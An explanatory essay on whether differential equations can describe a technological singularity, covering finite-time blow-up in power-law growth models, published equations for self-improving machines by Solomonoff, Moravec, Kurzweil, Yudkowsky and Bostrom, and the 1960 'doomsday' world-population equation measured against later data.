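# Can differential equations describe a technological singularity?

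## What does it mean for an equation to have a singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, especially machine intelligence, advances so quickly that human affairs cannot go on as before. The term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a finite value. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) cites an early example from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history.

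Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to make the comparison exact by writing differential equations, which give a quantity's rate of change in terms of its present value. Some of these equations have solutions that go to infinity at a finite time, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity, or blow-up. The equations about machine intelligence mostly try to formalise one short argument from 1965.

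### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose a machine far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

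In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) breaks the argument into steps. He starts with the first machine that is more intelligent than its creator and calls the difference in intelligence δ. That machine designs a successor that is more intelligent still by at least δ, the successor does the same, and after enough rounds there is a machine far beyond any human. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes how this could fail: a 10 per cent gain in one generation might yield only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines would then keep improving forever without an intelligence explosion, because the gains compound to a total of only about 21 per cent.

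The argument also describes progress by generation rather than by year, whereas a differential equation includes time from the start. To conclude that progress will be fast, Chalmers adds the premise that the later machines will run on much faster hardware than brains.

### The power law

Let A stand for the ability of AI systems. In recent models A usually means algorithmic efficiency, that is, how little computation a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Good's feedback then becomes the statement that the rate of improvement depends on A. The form that economists commonly use, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is a power law:

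dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k scales the rate of improvement, and the exponent p measures how strongly present ability feeds back into that rate. When A doubles, the rate is multiplied by 2^p, so it doubles at p = 1, quadruples at p = 2, and rises by only 41 per cent at p = 0.5.

To solve the equation, put everything that involves A on one side, which gives A^(−p) dA = k dt, and integrate from the starting level A0. For any p other than 1 the result is

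A(t) = [A0^(1−p) − (p − 1)kt]^(1/(1−p))

With p below 1, the term in square brackets grows steadily, and A grows as a power of time: in a straight line for p = 0, as the square of time for p = 0.5. With p equal to 1 the integral is a logarithm, and the solution is the exponential A0·e^(kt), which has a constant percentage growth rate. With p above 1 the bracket shrinks. Its exponent is now negative, so A goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at

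t* = A0^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

Near that date, A behaves like 1/(t* − t) raised to the power 1/(p − 1), which is hyperbolic growth. The table gives the solutions for A0 = 1 and k = 1, and the time A takes to grow a millionfold.

| Exponent p | Solution A(t) | Date of infinity t* | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | none | 999,999 |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)^2 | none | 1,998 |
| 1 | e^t | none | 13.8 |
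| 1.01 | (100/(100 − t))^100 | 100 | 12.9 |
| 1.1 | (10/(10 − t))^10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | (2/(2 − t))^2 | 2 | 1.998 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 1 | 0.999999 |

The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same pattern by writing the exponent as (n+1)/n, which puts the singularity at t = n. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) reports being surprised that an exponent of only 2 was enough to produce a singularity. As the exponent falls towards 1, the singularity happens later, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

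A can pass every finite level in a finite time because each doubling is shorter than the one before by a constant proportion. At p = 2, the first doubling takes half a time unit, the next a quarter and the one after that an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. At p = 1.01, each doubling takes only about 0.7 per cent less time than the one before, but the total time is still finite, at 100 units.

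In the table, raising p from 1 to 1.01 gives the equation a singularity but only shortens the time to grow a millionfold from 13.8 units to 12.9. At p = 1.01, t* is also almost no guide to when the important growth happens, because A has already multiplied by about 10^30 halfway there. At p = 2, t* and the time to grow a millionfold are nearly equal. So t* is a useful summary of an explosion only when p is well above 1.

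### A test for any equation

Nothing in Good's argument requires a power law. Ord therefore works with the general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function, and asks when its solution blows up. While ability is at level A it is rising at speed f(A), so a small further gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from A0 all the way to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to ∞

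Provided that f stays positive, so that A keeps growing, the equation has a singularity if this integral is finite and none if it is infinite. For the power law, the integral is finite exactly when p is above 1, and it gives the date already found.

Super-exponential growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate rises without limit, always ends in a singularity in the power-law family, but not in every equation. In dA/dt = A·log(A), the percentage growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A·log(A)) is log(log(A)), which also increases without bound, though extremely slowly, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. Substituting u = log(A) gives du/dt = u, so log(A) grows exponentially and A grows as a double exponential, A0^(e^t), which is finite at every date. From a start of about 2.7, A reaches 15 after one time unit, 1,600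 after two, 530 million after three and about 5 × 10^23 after four.

A small change brings the singularity back. Moravec solved dA/dt = A(1 + log(A)) and got a double exponential; squaring the bracket gave a solution that is infinite at t = 1. Multiplying by the logarithm of the logarithm instead produces a triple exponential with no singularity, and one can go on adding logarithms in this way indefinitely. The gap between exponential growth and blow-up therefore has something in it, but it is narrow. Ord thinks an equation could plausibly land there if A counted AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. Ord also grants that duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily knock it out again. (All of this treats improvement as continuous. When it comes in discrete rounds the conditions for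 a singularity become much stricter.)

The test depends on the values of f all the way to infinity, so measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity without a strong assumption about the form of f. Suppose some measure A of AI ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Ord points out that if the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which has no singularity. The early data could still be mistaken for the start of a hyperbola. Conversely, the equation dA/dt = e^A, started from A = 0, has a singularity at t = 1, but A is still only 4.6 when 99 per cent of that time has passed.

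### Three things people mean by the word

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, three of which matter for judging equations. One is the infinity just described, which is a property of a model.

The second comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who did the most to popularize the word. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for the point at which machines more intelligent than humans appear and "our models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate past it. This kind of singularity is a limit on prediction and need not involve infinity. The solution 1/(1 − t) blows up at t = 1 but is perfectly predictable at every moment before then, and a superhuman machine that improved slowly could still do things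 nobody foresaw.

The third meaning is a rapid acceleration of progress, whatever its final shape. This includes Chalmers's preferred sense, an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything diverges. How fast progress must be to qualify is not settled. The philosopher David Thorstad observes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in percentage terms, and that it can be slow. At 2 per cent a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty. Thorstad says that most proponents therefore assume faster growth, commonly hyperbolic, and that this very strong assumption needs correspondingly strong evidence. He seems right about hyperbolic growth, but his point has less force against rapid change as such, since, as Ord notes, a steady tenfold speed-up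 would produce a decade's progress each year without altering the shape of the curve.

Mixing these meanings causes confusion. In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims of three schools of thought about the singularity contradict one another. For example, anyone who extends today's smooth trends to 2099 is denying both that superhuman minds would make the future unpredictable and that they would speed up progress.

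### Can anyone model what lies beyond a horizon?

Vinge's sense of "singularity" suggests an objection to describing one with equations. If models fail once minds smarter than ours arrive, an equation that continues past that moment describes something its author cannot know about. Yudkowsky's essay gives the strong version of this objection, which is that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you have to play chess at least as well as Deep Blue.

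The usual reply is that predicting the rate of progress requires much less detail than predicting its content. Somebody who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still be confident that it will beat a beginner. Good took this position from the outset. He wrote "who am I to guess" about the principles that later machines would devise, but still argued that those machines would be better. The point came up again when Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's idea on an email list. Hal Finney disputed the popular comparison of humans facing superhuman minds to insects facing humans. He argued that insects do have a crude model of people and that it works, since a butterfly that avoids large animals also avoids human collectors. Vinge took a milder position in the debate than in his 1993 essay. He claimed only that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less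 understandable" than past advances, and he left room for speculation about what would follow. The economist Robin Hanson complained that this amounted to saying big changes will come when superhumans do.

The reply supports modelling a rate, but not any particular rate law. An exponent estimated from human research describes how that research responds to more effort and better tools, and superhuman designers might not face the same returns. Sandberg thought an intelligence explosion might be the hardest problem in the field for this reason, since modelling it seems to require some way to bound the capacities and growth rates of minds unlike any we know. So the horizon is more a reason to distrust the values of p and k beyond the human range than a reason to write no equation.

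### Why nobody expects infinity

Hardly anyone who uses these models believes that ability will actually become infinite. Sandberg found "few, if any" who considered infinite progress plausible, and Ord is unsure whether anyone now working on the subject does. The basic reason, according to Chalmers, is that the doublings cannot continue forever under known physics, or under any physics in which energy is finite.

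Sandberg discusses the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who require that under any plausible law for the growth of knowledge, knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and doesn't start from zero at a finite date in the past. The first condition rules out p above 1 and the second rules out p below 1, leaving only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that no one should expect a highly simplified model to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists take them to mark where the theory stops applying.

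This answer is persuasive. In population biology, exponential growth describes the early increase of a population well even though crowding eventually stops it, and a fuller equation adds a limiting term that is negligible at first and dominant later. Hyperbolic growth can be limited in the same way. Suppose the limit on A is a million times its starting level. At p = 2, the curve without a limiting term reaches that level a millionth of a time unit before t*, so the hyperbola could be a good guide over nearly six orders of magnitude of ability and still wrongly predict that A becomes infinite. But the argument works only if the limit is high. If progress saturates after A has tripled, a hyperbola and an exponential are hard to tell apart in noisy data, so the singularity adds nothing to the description.

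### What a successful model would have to do

If a literal infinity is not the test of a model, we need another. Ord counts a model as successful if it fits a substantial stretch of the trajectory better than equally simple alternatives and explains the acceleration. Sandberg asks less of a model's predictions and values models mainly because they force people to state their assumptions and show how the outcome depends on them. Many readers want a date for the singularity. An equation can meet one of these demands and fail another.

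The least demanding task for such an equation is to explain a mechanism. It has to identify a quantity that actually feeds back into its own growth, and how it does so. Good's argument supplies a candidate, and writing it as dA/dt = f(A) shows which claim a critic can dispute, that f keeps rising with A. A model can describe the mechanism correctly even if its parameter values are unknown.

More information is needed to predict whether progress will slow down, settle into an exponential, or grow super-exponentially, with or without a singularity. For a power law, we need to know which side of 1 the exponent p is on and how long it stays there. In the general case, we need to know the shape of f at levels of ability that no one has yet observed. The type of growth is hardest to predict when p is near 1, because a tiny error in p changes the type, but the millionfold column of the table suggests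 that the type also matters least there.

Calculating the date of a singularity requires both the exponent p and today's percentage growth rate g, written as a decimal. The time remaining is t* = 1/((p − 1)g). If ability is growing at 50 per cent a year, an exponent of 1.1 puts the singularity 20 years away and an exponent of 1.05 puts it 40 years away, while with 0.95 there is no singularity. Researchers can also get a date without modelling any mechanism, by fitting a hyperbola to past data and finding where it goes vertical. Some of the best-known dates based on historical data come from such fits.

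## What equations have been written for self-improving machines?

Several researchers have written and solved equations for how machines might speed up their own improvement. These equations propose a reason for the acceleration, whereas a curve fitted to past data gives only a date. Some of the solutions reach infinity in a finite time. Whether they do nearly always depends on one assumption, which a reader can find without solving the equation.

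### Money that buys researchers

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff wrote an early model of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He supposes that machines with human-level ability in computer science already exist. Training the first one is expensive but copying it is cheap, so money can buy extra researchers. Let c be the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. If people spend money on machines at a steady rate M, the community grows at the rate

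dc/dt = Mx

Research by that community makes computing cheaper:

d(log x)/dt = Ac

The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of x. Solomonoff sets A at 0.1733 a year, so that x doubles every four years while c stays at 1. If the community is twice as large, x doubles every two years.

Eliminating x gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + M. The squared term dominates once c is large, so this is essentially the power law with p = 2. For any positive M, c becomes infinite in a finite time. A rate of M = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting prices. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.62 years for M = 1, 11.11 years for M = 0.1 and 21.51 years for M = 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes this take less than five times as long, because falling prices make up for much of the missing money.

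Solomonoff thought M = 0.1 was a reasonable guess. Hardware with the power of a brain cost perhaps ten million dollars in 1985. If its price halved repeatedly for forty years, ten thousand such machines would cost 100 million dollars, and a budget of ten million a year would buy a tenth of them each year. With M = 0.1, the community takes more than five years to double, and it reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the solution becomes infinite. Solomonoff did not believe the very end of the curve and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

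The second equation already implies a singularity. In it, a community of fixed size makes computing exponentially cheaper forever, so a year of work always brings the same percentage gain, however much people have already discovered. Once those gains also enlarge the community, growth must be faster than exponential. Solomonoff himself identified the continuing exponential fall in cost as the critical assumption. That fall had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and he admitted he had only faith that more would be discovered.

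### Knowledge and computing speed

Moravec's first attempt, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), uses only two variables, "world knowledge" W and computing speed V. He assumes that V = e^W, so adding a fixed amount of knowledge always multiplies speed by the same factor. When a constant number of humans do all the work, knowledge grows steadily, dW/dt = 1, and speed grows as e^t, which is Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement of computer chips. When computers do all the work, dW/dt = V, and the solution is V = −1/t, which goes to infinity as t rises to zero.

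Moravec considered a mixture of the two the most realistic case. Humans keep working at their steady pace while computers contribute more and more, so dW/dt = 1 + V. In terms of speed alone this becomes

dV/dt = V + V²

The first term is the human contribution and the second is the machines'. The solution, V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), follows Moore's law closely for most of its history. If speed doubles every 18 months when humans work alone, the curve is only 5 per cent above an ordinary exponential six and a half years before the singularity. The machines' contribution matches the human one only 18 months before the singularity. A long record of smooth exponential progress would therefore be no evidence against this equation.

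But Moravec thought that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic". It holds if innovations are independent, as when a faster sorting algorithm, a simpler processor design and a better circuit technology multiply one another's effects. New knowledge can also make old knowledge obsolete, though, and searching a growing stock of knowledge takes more computation. So he tried weaker assumptions. The singularity remained when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root or fourth root, and disappeared only at V = W, where growth becomes exponential. It returned with V = W², which he illustrated with a world in which knowledge improves each computer and also increases the number of computers by the same factor.

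In 1999 he could not solve the cases between V = W and V = W². The power-law solution in his 2003 note, given earlier, showed that any exponent above 1 is enough to produce a singularity. His result depends much less on the optimistic exponential than he had feared, but it does require speed to keep rising more than in proportion to knowledge.

### Why Kurzweil's equations stay finite

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the word "singularity", used the same two variables in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He makes computing power proportional to knowledge, W, and the growth of knowledge proportional to computing power. Together these give dW/dt = kW, whose solution is an ordinary exponential with no mathematical singularity.

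His data seemed to rise faster than that. Using 49 historical machines, Kurzweil found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. So he added a third variable, the resources N that society spends on computation, and let N grow exponentially. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V, which gives

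dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W

The percentage growth rate of W is itself an exponential, so W is a double exponential, which is finite at every date. (The formula Kurzweil printed in 2001 reduces to an exponential of t², which is slower. The correct solution is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.)

The solution stays finite because N grows independently of W. Sandberg saw no clear reason why it should, since a more productive economy can afford more computers. Even the slightest feedback from W to N would make W infinite in finite time. For example, if N rises only as the tenth root of W, dW/dt is proportional to W^1.1, which is enough to produce a singularity. Kurzweil's appendix attributes the economy's exponential growth to the growing power of technology, so his account includes the feedback but his equations omit it.

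The appendix also works through equations in which W reaches infinity in finite time, including dW/dt = W² and every other power of W above 1. Kurzweil rejects them because infinite knowledge seems impossible with finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matches the data. The match with the data is the better reason, since growth could still be hyperbolic until finite resources limited it. He instead proposes dW/dt = W + W·log(W), which Moravec had found gives a double exponential. The logarithm represents a network effect. Kurzweil argues that if the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double, so the value of a network of n users grows as n·log(n). The engineer Bob Metcalfe had proposed n², which would have produced a singularity.

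### Researchers who run on their own chips

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) tried to define exactly how a self-improving system differs from one that merely benefits from its own products. He gives the example of a man who buys one bond. If the man spends the interest every year, his income is slightly higher but never accelerates. If he reinvests the interest, his wealth grows exponentially. Yudkowsky's general rule is to replace y = F(t), which describes a process driven by outside forces, with dy/dt = F(y) for a self-improving one.

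The test for such a loop is to give the system a sudden boost and see whether its growth rate jumps. Yudkowsky guessed that the chipmaker Intel would fail it. Engineers restricted to ten-year-old computers might need nineteen months per doubling instead of eighteen, and with computers from ten years in the future they might need seventeen. (One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such old hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together.)

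He then imagined that the engineers themselves were simulated people running on the chips they designed, along with the rest of the economy. Let y be the time that passes for them. If chip speed grows exponentially in *their* time, then dy/dt = e^y, and y reaches infinity at a finite date. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, and the one after that takes four and a half. These intervals add up to 36 months, or about 26 if speed rises continuously instead of in jumps. Chips that are six doublings better would make these engineers progress 64 times as fast, so they pass the test that Intel fails.

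This is Moravec's equation dW/dt = V with research time in place of knowledge, and it reaches infinity for the same reason. Yudkowsky adds the claim that Moore's law depends on the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting, not on calendar time. He points out that past data cannot distinguish the two, because human brains have always run at the same speed. He prefers research time on causal grounds, which seems right. But to get the singularity, he also has to assume that robots, sensors and factories speed up by the same factor, and to postpone physical limits. He said the scenario was unrealistic.

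The rule does not always produce an explosion. A process that grows as t² becomes a hyperbola, but one that grows linearly becomes only an exponential, and one that grows as log(t) becomes only slightly faster than linear. In the post's comments, Robin Hanson argued that the model left out items found in even the simplest standard growth models, and that factors can encourage one another in a loop without producing acceleration. Yudkowsky conceded that most self-improving AI systems would not take off.

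### Optimization power and recalcitrance

The best-known and least specific equation in the field comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It sets the rate of change in a system's intelligence equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom called the expression "merely qualitative" until somebody defines how to measure its terms. It is mainly useful for separating the question of how much effort will go in from the question of how hard the work will be.

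The effort can come from people or from the system. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point where the system starts to contribute more than people do. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, took the system's contribution to be proportional to its intelligence I and solved two cases. With constant recalcitrance k, dI/dt = (aI + b)/k, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the rate of improvement levels off at a constant, and intelligence then grows linearly. Bostrom had mentioned rising recalcitrance, in a passage about easy improvements coming first, although Benthall wrote that he had not. But Bostrom argued that recalcitrance would probably be low at the critical stage.

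The third case is falling recalcitrance. *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, derives it from history. Suppose that people have applied a constant effort c to computing while performance grew exponentially. Then recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/I, and dI/dt = cI. When the system adds its own intelligence to the effort, the equation becomes

dI/dt = (c + I)I

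This blows up, and for c = 1 it is identical to Moravec's equation with humans and computers working together.

This result depends on the assumption that effort was constant. If effort had instead grown as fast as performance, the same exponential record would imply constant recalcitrance, and self-improvement would produce only exponential growth. If effort had grown at half the percentage rate of performance, recalcitrance would have fallen as 1/√I, and the exponent p would be 1.5. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring how much research went into the improvement, as well as the improvement itself.

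Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance don't help much in determining the exponent p either. *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, from an online discussion of his chapter, contains the objection that the main reasons are one-off gains, such as spare hardware or written material that a new system could suddenly use. In the equation, a one-off gain multiplies the speed of improvement once but leaves p unchanged, so it can make a takeoff faster without making it singular. The case for an explosion therefore has to depend on growing optimization power, as Bostrom intended, according to the discussion.

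*Modelling Continuous Progress* lets self-improvement begin gradually by multiplying the system's contribution by a fraction that rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as intelligence increases. The singularity remains because the fraction ends near 1, but growth begins to accelerate earlier and more smoothly. In one run, scaled to an economy that at first doubles every 23 years, successive doublings took nine years, four years and about one year in the gradual version, compared with 23 years, 23 years and about one year in the sudden version. The post describes this scaling as irresponsible and the parameters as fairly random, so the figures only illustrate how much warning a gradual start could give.

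Benthall accepts, for the sake of argument, that exponential growth in intelligence would count as an explosion. This is a generous assumption, because exponential growth can be slow, and even fast exponential growth may not amount to an explosion. The computer scientist Ed Felten noted in a post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, that computing power had grown by about 60 per cent a year for decades. In his view, this ten-billion-fold improvement had not fundamentally changed human existence.

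Benthall's own case against an explosion concerns prediction, which he regards as a central part of intelligence. An ideal reasoner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and a program cannot apply the rule better than perfectly or run faster than its hardware permits. To improve further, it needs more data and better machines from the outside world. Rewriting software must therefore eventually hit a limit, but the argument does not establish how far away that limit is. Exact Bayesian calculation takes so much computation for most problems that real programs may have a very long way to go. Benthall himself says the argument is not decisive.

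### When research gets harder

Most of the disagreement so far is about how much ability a given amount of research produces. A toy model can represent this relationship with a function f. Let R now stand for all the research done to date and I for the ability of the machines. The machines do research at the rate I, so dR/dt = I, and their ability depends on the research done so far, so I = f(R).

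If f(R) = R^(1/2), quadrupling the research doubles ability. The equation dR/dt = R^(1/2) then makes the square root of R rise at a constant rate, so R grows as t² and I, which equals that square root, grows linearly. If f(R) = R^(2/3), the cube root of R rises at a constant rate, so R grows as t³ and I as t². If f(R) = R, both grow exponentially. The table gives other cases. For any power f(R) = R^a, dI/dt is proportional to I^p, with p = 2 − 1/a.

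| Ability as a function of research | How ability grows over time | Exponent p |
|---|---|---|
| log(R) | roughly as log(t) | not a power law |
| R^(1/2) | as t | 0 |
| R^(2/3) | as t² | 0.5 |
| R | exponentially | 1 |
| R² | as 1/(t* − t)² | 1.5 |
| e^R | as 1/(t* − t) | 2 |

A sceptic can find strong support in the upper half of the table. In each of the first three rows, machines do ever more research, as Good described, but the percentage growth of their ability falls towards zero. Even exponential growth requires that doubling the research always doubles the ability, which is seldom true of creative work.

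One reply is that doubling the research can more than double ability. If new ideas each cut the computation needed for a task by a tenth, their effects multiply, and ability grows exponentially with the number of ideas. This was Moravec's original assumption, shown in the last row of the table. Kurzweil agreed that the effects of innovations generally multiply, so he called his own proportional rule conservative.

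But the reply counts ideas, whereas the table counts research, and ideas may become scarcer. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, according to which the number of first-rate findings rises only with the logarithm of total investment in science. Combining multiplying ideas with Rescher's law gives a power of R again. Suppose that each doubling of accumulated research yields one more major idea. If an idea raises ability by 50 per cent, a is about 0.58 and growth is slower than exponential. An idea that doubles ability makes a equal to 1, and one that triples it makes a about 1.58, with a singularity. Neither "ideas multiply" nor "ideas get harder to find" settles the matter alone, because the outcome depends on which effect is larger. The exponent a is what recent economic work calls the returns to research, r. (Its value also depends on the scale chosen for ability.)

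Another reply is that the toy model holds the number of computers fixed. Sandberg's survey includes a growth model in which research uses existing knowledge and capital, and society reinvests part of its output in more capital. With a constant population, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to K^β·A^θ, where K is capital and A is technology. The model can blow up when β + θ exceeds 1. If both exponents are 0.6, knowledge grows only as a power of time when capital is fixed, and capital growth slows when knowledge is fixed, but the two growing together produce a singularity. Moravec's V = W² worked the same way, because knowledge improved the computers and also increased their number. Letting capital grow makes an explosion easier to get, but the explosion then depends on how fast people or machines can build factories and chips.

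### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats as an open problem how much additional thinking an AI gains when it invests its thinking in a larger, faster or better-designed mind. He illustrates this with a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

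In Yudkowsky's scenario for k below 1, the "intelligence fizzle", exponentially more computing produces only linear gains. An investment of work w then returns log(w), and reinvesting that return yields log(w + log(w)). For w = 1,000, the first return is 6.908, the next is 6.915, and after that it hardly changes. With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually, a view Yudkowsky roughly attributes to Hanson. With k far above 1, an AI that can rewrite its own software or acquire more hardware improves faster than people can respond.

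The parameter k is easy to confuse with p. In a reactor with a constant k above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially because each generation takes as long as the last, so k does not determine whether there is a singularity. k alone also does not determine how fast the number grows. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons were released late. Without that delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

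Yudkowsky offers human evolution as evidence for high returns. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain does not seem to become exponentially harder. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It counts against the fizzle, at least over the range of ability that evolution covered, but it is no evidence that p is above 1, because the brains were not designing their successors. Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled the question, and proposed that each side write down its curve of returns so that historical evidence could refute some of the curves.

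### What the equations have in common

Sandberg argued that explosive models are abundant because they are easy to produce. The most solid finding of his survey, in his view, was that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. This is a finding about equations, and he added that the real issue was whether models with a strong connection to reality behave the same way.

A dramatic outcome does not require acceleration. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine ability rises at a constant rate from far below the human level. For a long time nobody notices much. The machines then pass through the narrow range of human ability and beyond it.

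In 2013 Yudkowsky remarked that none of the existing formal work dealt with Good's idea that smarter minds design still smarter ones. Solomonoff's model adds researchers, Yudkowsky's own speeds up simulated engineers, and Moravec's and Kurzweil's add computation. Yudkowsky doubted that these are interchangeable with better minds, because a chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume but cannot do in four years what a human does in one. Bostrom's equation includes intelligence but gives no unit for measuring it. The models that can be solved therefore describe an explosion in the amount of research, and treat better minds as equivalent to more research.

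## What does the record of population and economic growth show?

In the machine models, discoveries increase the number of researchers, who then make more discoveries. Human populations grew in a similar way for thousands of years. Better farming and medicine allowed more people to survive, and some of them improved farming and medicine further. Data on past population and output therefore allow a much longer test of self-accelerating equations than data on computers do. The most famous equation fitted to the historical data reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

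### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the simplest equation of population biology, dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of individuals and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. For fruit flies in a milk bottle, a falls as N rises, because the flies compete for food. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, proposed the opposite for humans. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards and improving its living conditions. They let a increase as a power of N:

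a = a0·N^(1/k)

This gives the power law with p = 1 + 1/k. Its solution is N = K/τ^k, where K is a constant and τ is the number of years left until the population becomes infinite.

They then found 24 apparently independent estimates of world population in the literature, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve fitted these estimates best with k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = 179 billion and a date of 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), give or take five and a half years. This made p about 2.01. The curve typically differed from the estimates by 7 per cent.

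The paper is partly a joke. It extends the formula backwards to a lone "Adam" 200 billion years ago, and it predicts that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". It also seriously proposes a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population constant by halving the birth rate. The subtitle's prediction that population will approach infinity is conditional on population growing as it has for two thousand years.

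In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern recounts that demographers and mathematicians wrote letters to the journal Science calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and that its authors vigorously defended it. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes Harold Dorn, who wrote in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time.

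It took about three decades. The economist Javier Birchenall returned to the paper in an October 2026 essay in Science. He found that the hyperbola was consistently more accurate than conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the actual population. The figures up to 1999 are from Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), and the 2022 figure is from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

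| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |

In 1974 the world had 14 per cent more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 Science ran an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which appears in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. MacEachern estimates that population fell behind the formula in about 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds it still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The gap then widened quickly. According to Pielke's *Doomsday Friday* (2026), the world had about 8.3 billion people on the predicted date, and the United Nations (UN) expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

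The formula failed earlier than the population totals suggest. Between 1960 and 1974 population grew by 2.1 per cent a year, faster than the formula's 1.7 per cent. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by only 1.7 per cent a year against the formula's 2.2, and over the next twelve years by 1.5 per cent against 3.0. The percentage growth rate had peaked somewhere between 1963, the year given in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and 1970, the year Johansen and Sornette give. For the next two decades population was still above the formula's curve, though by a shrinking margin, so anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the theory was doing well.

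### Births and deaths

The growth rate a combines birth and death rates, which behave differently. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that population had boomed because sanitation, nutrition and the germ theory of disease reduced child deaths, while families were not having many more children. There is a limit to how far death rates can fall. Parents tend to have fewer children once most survive, and education, contraception and the move to cities reduced births further. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is about the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had asked for. Population is still growing partly because death rates also fell.

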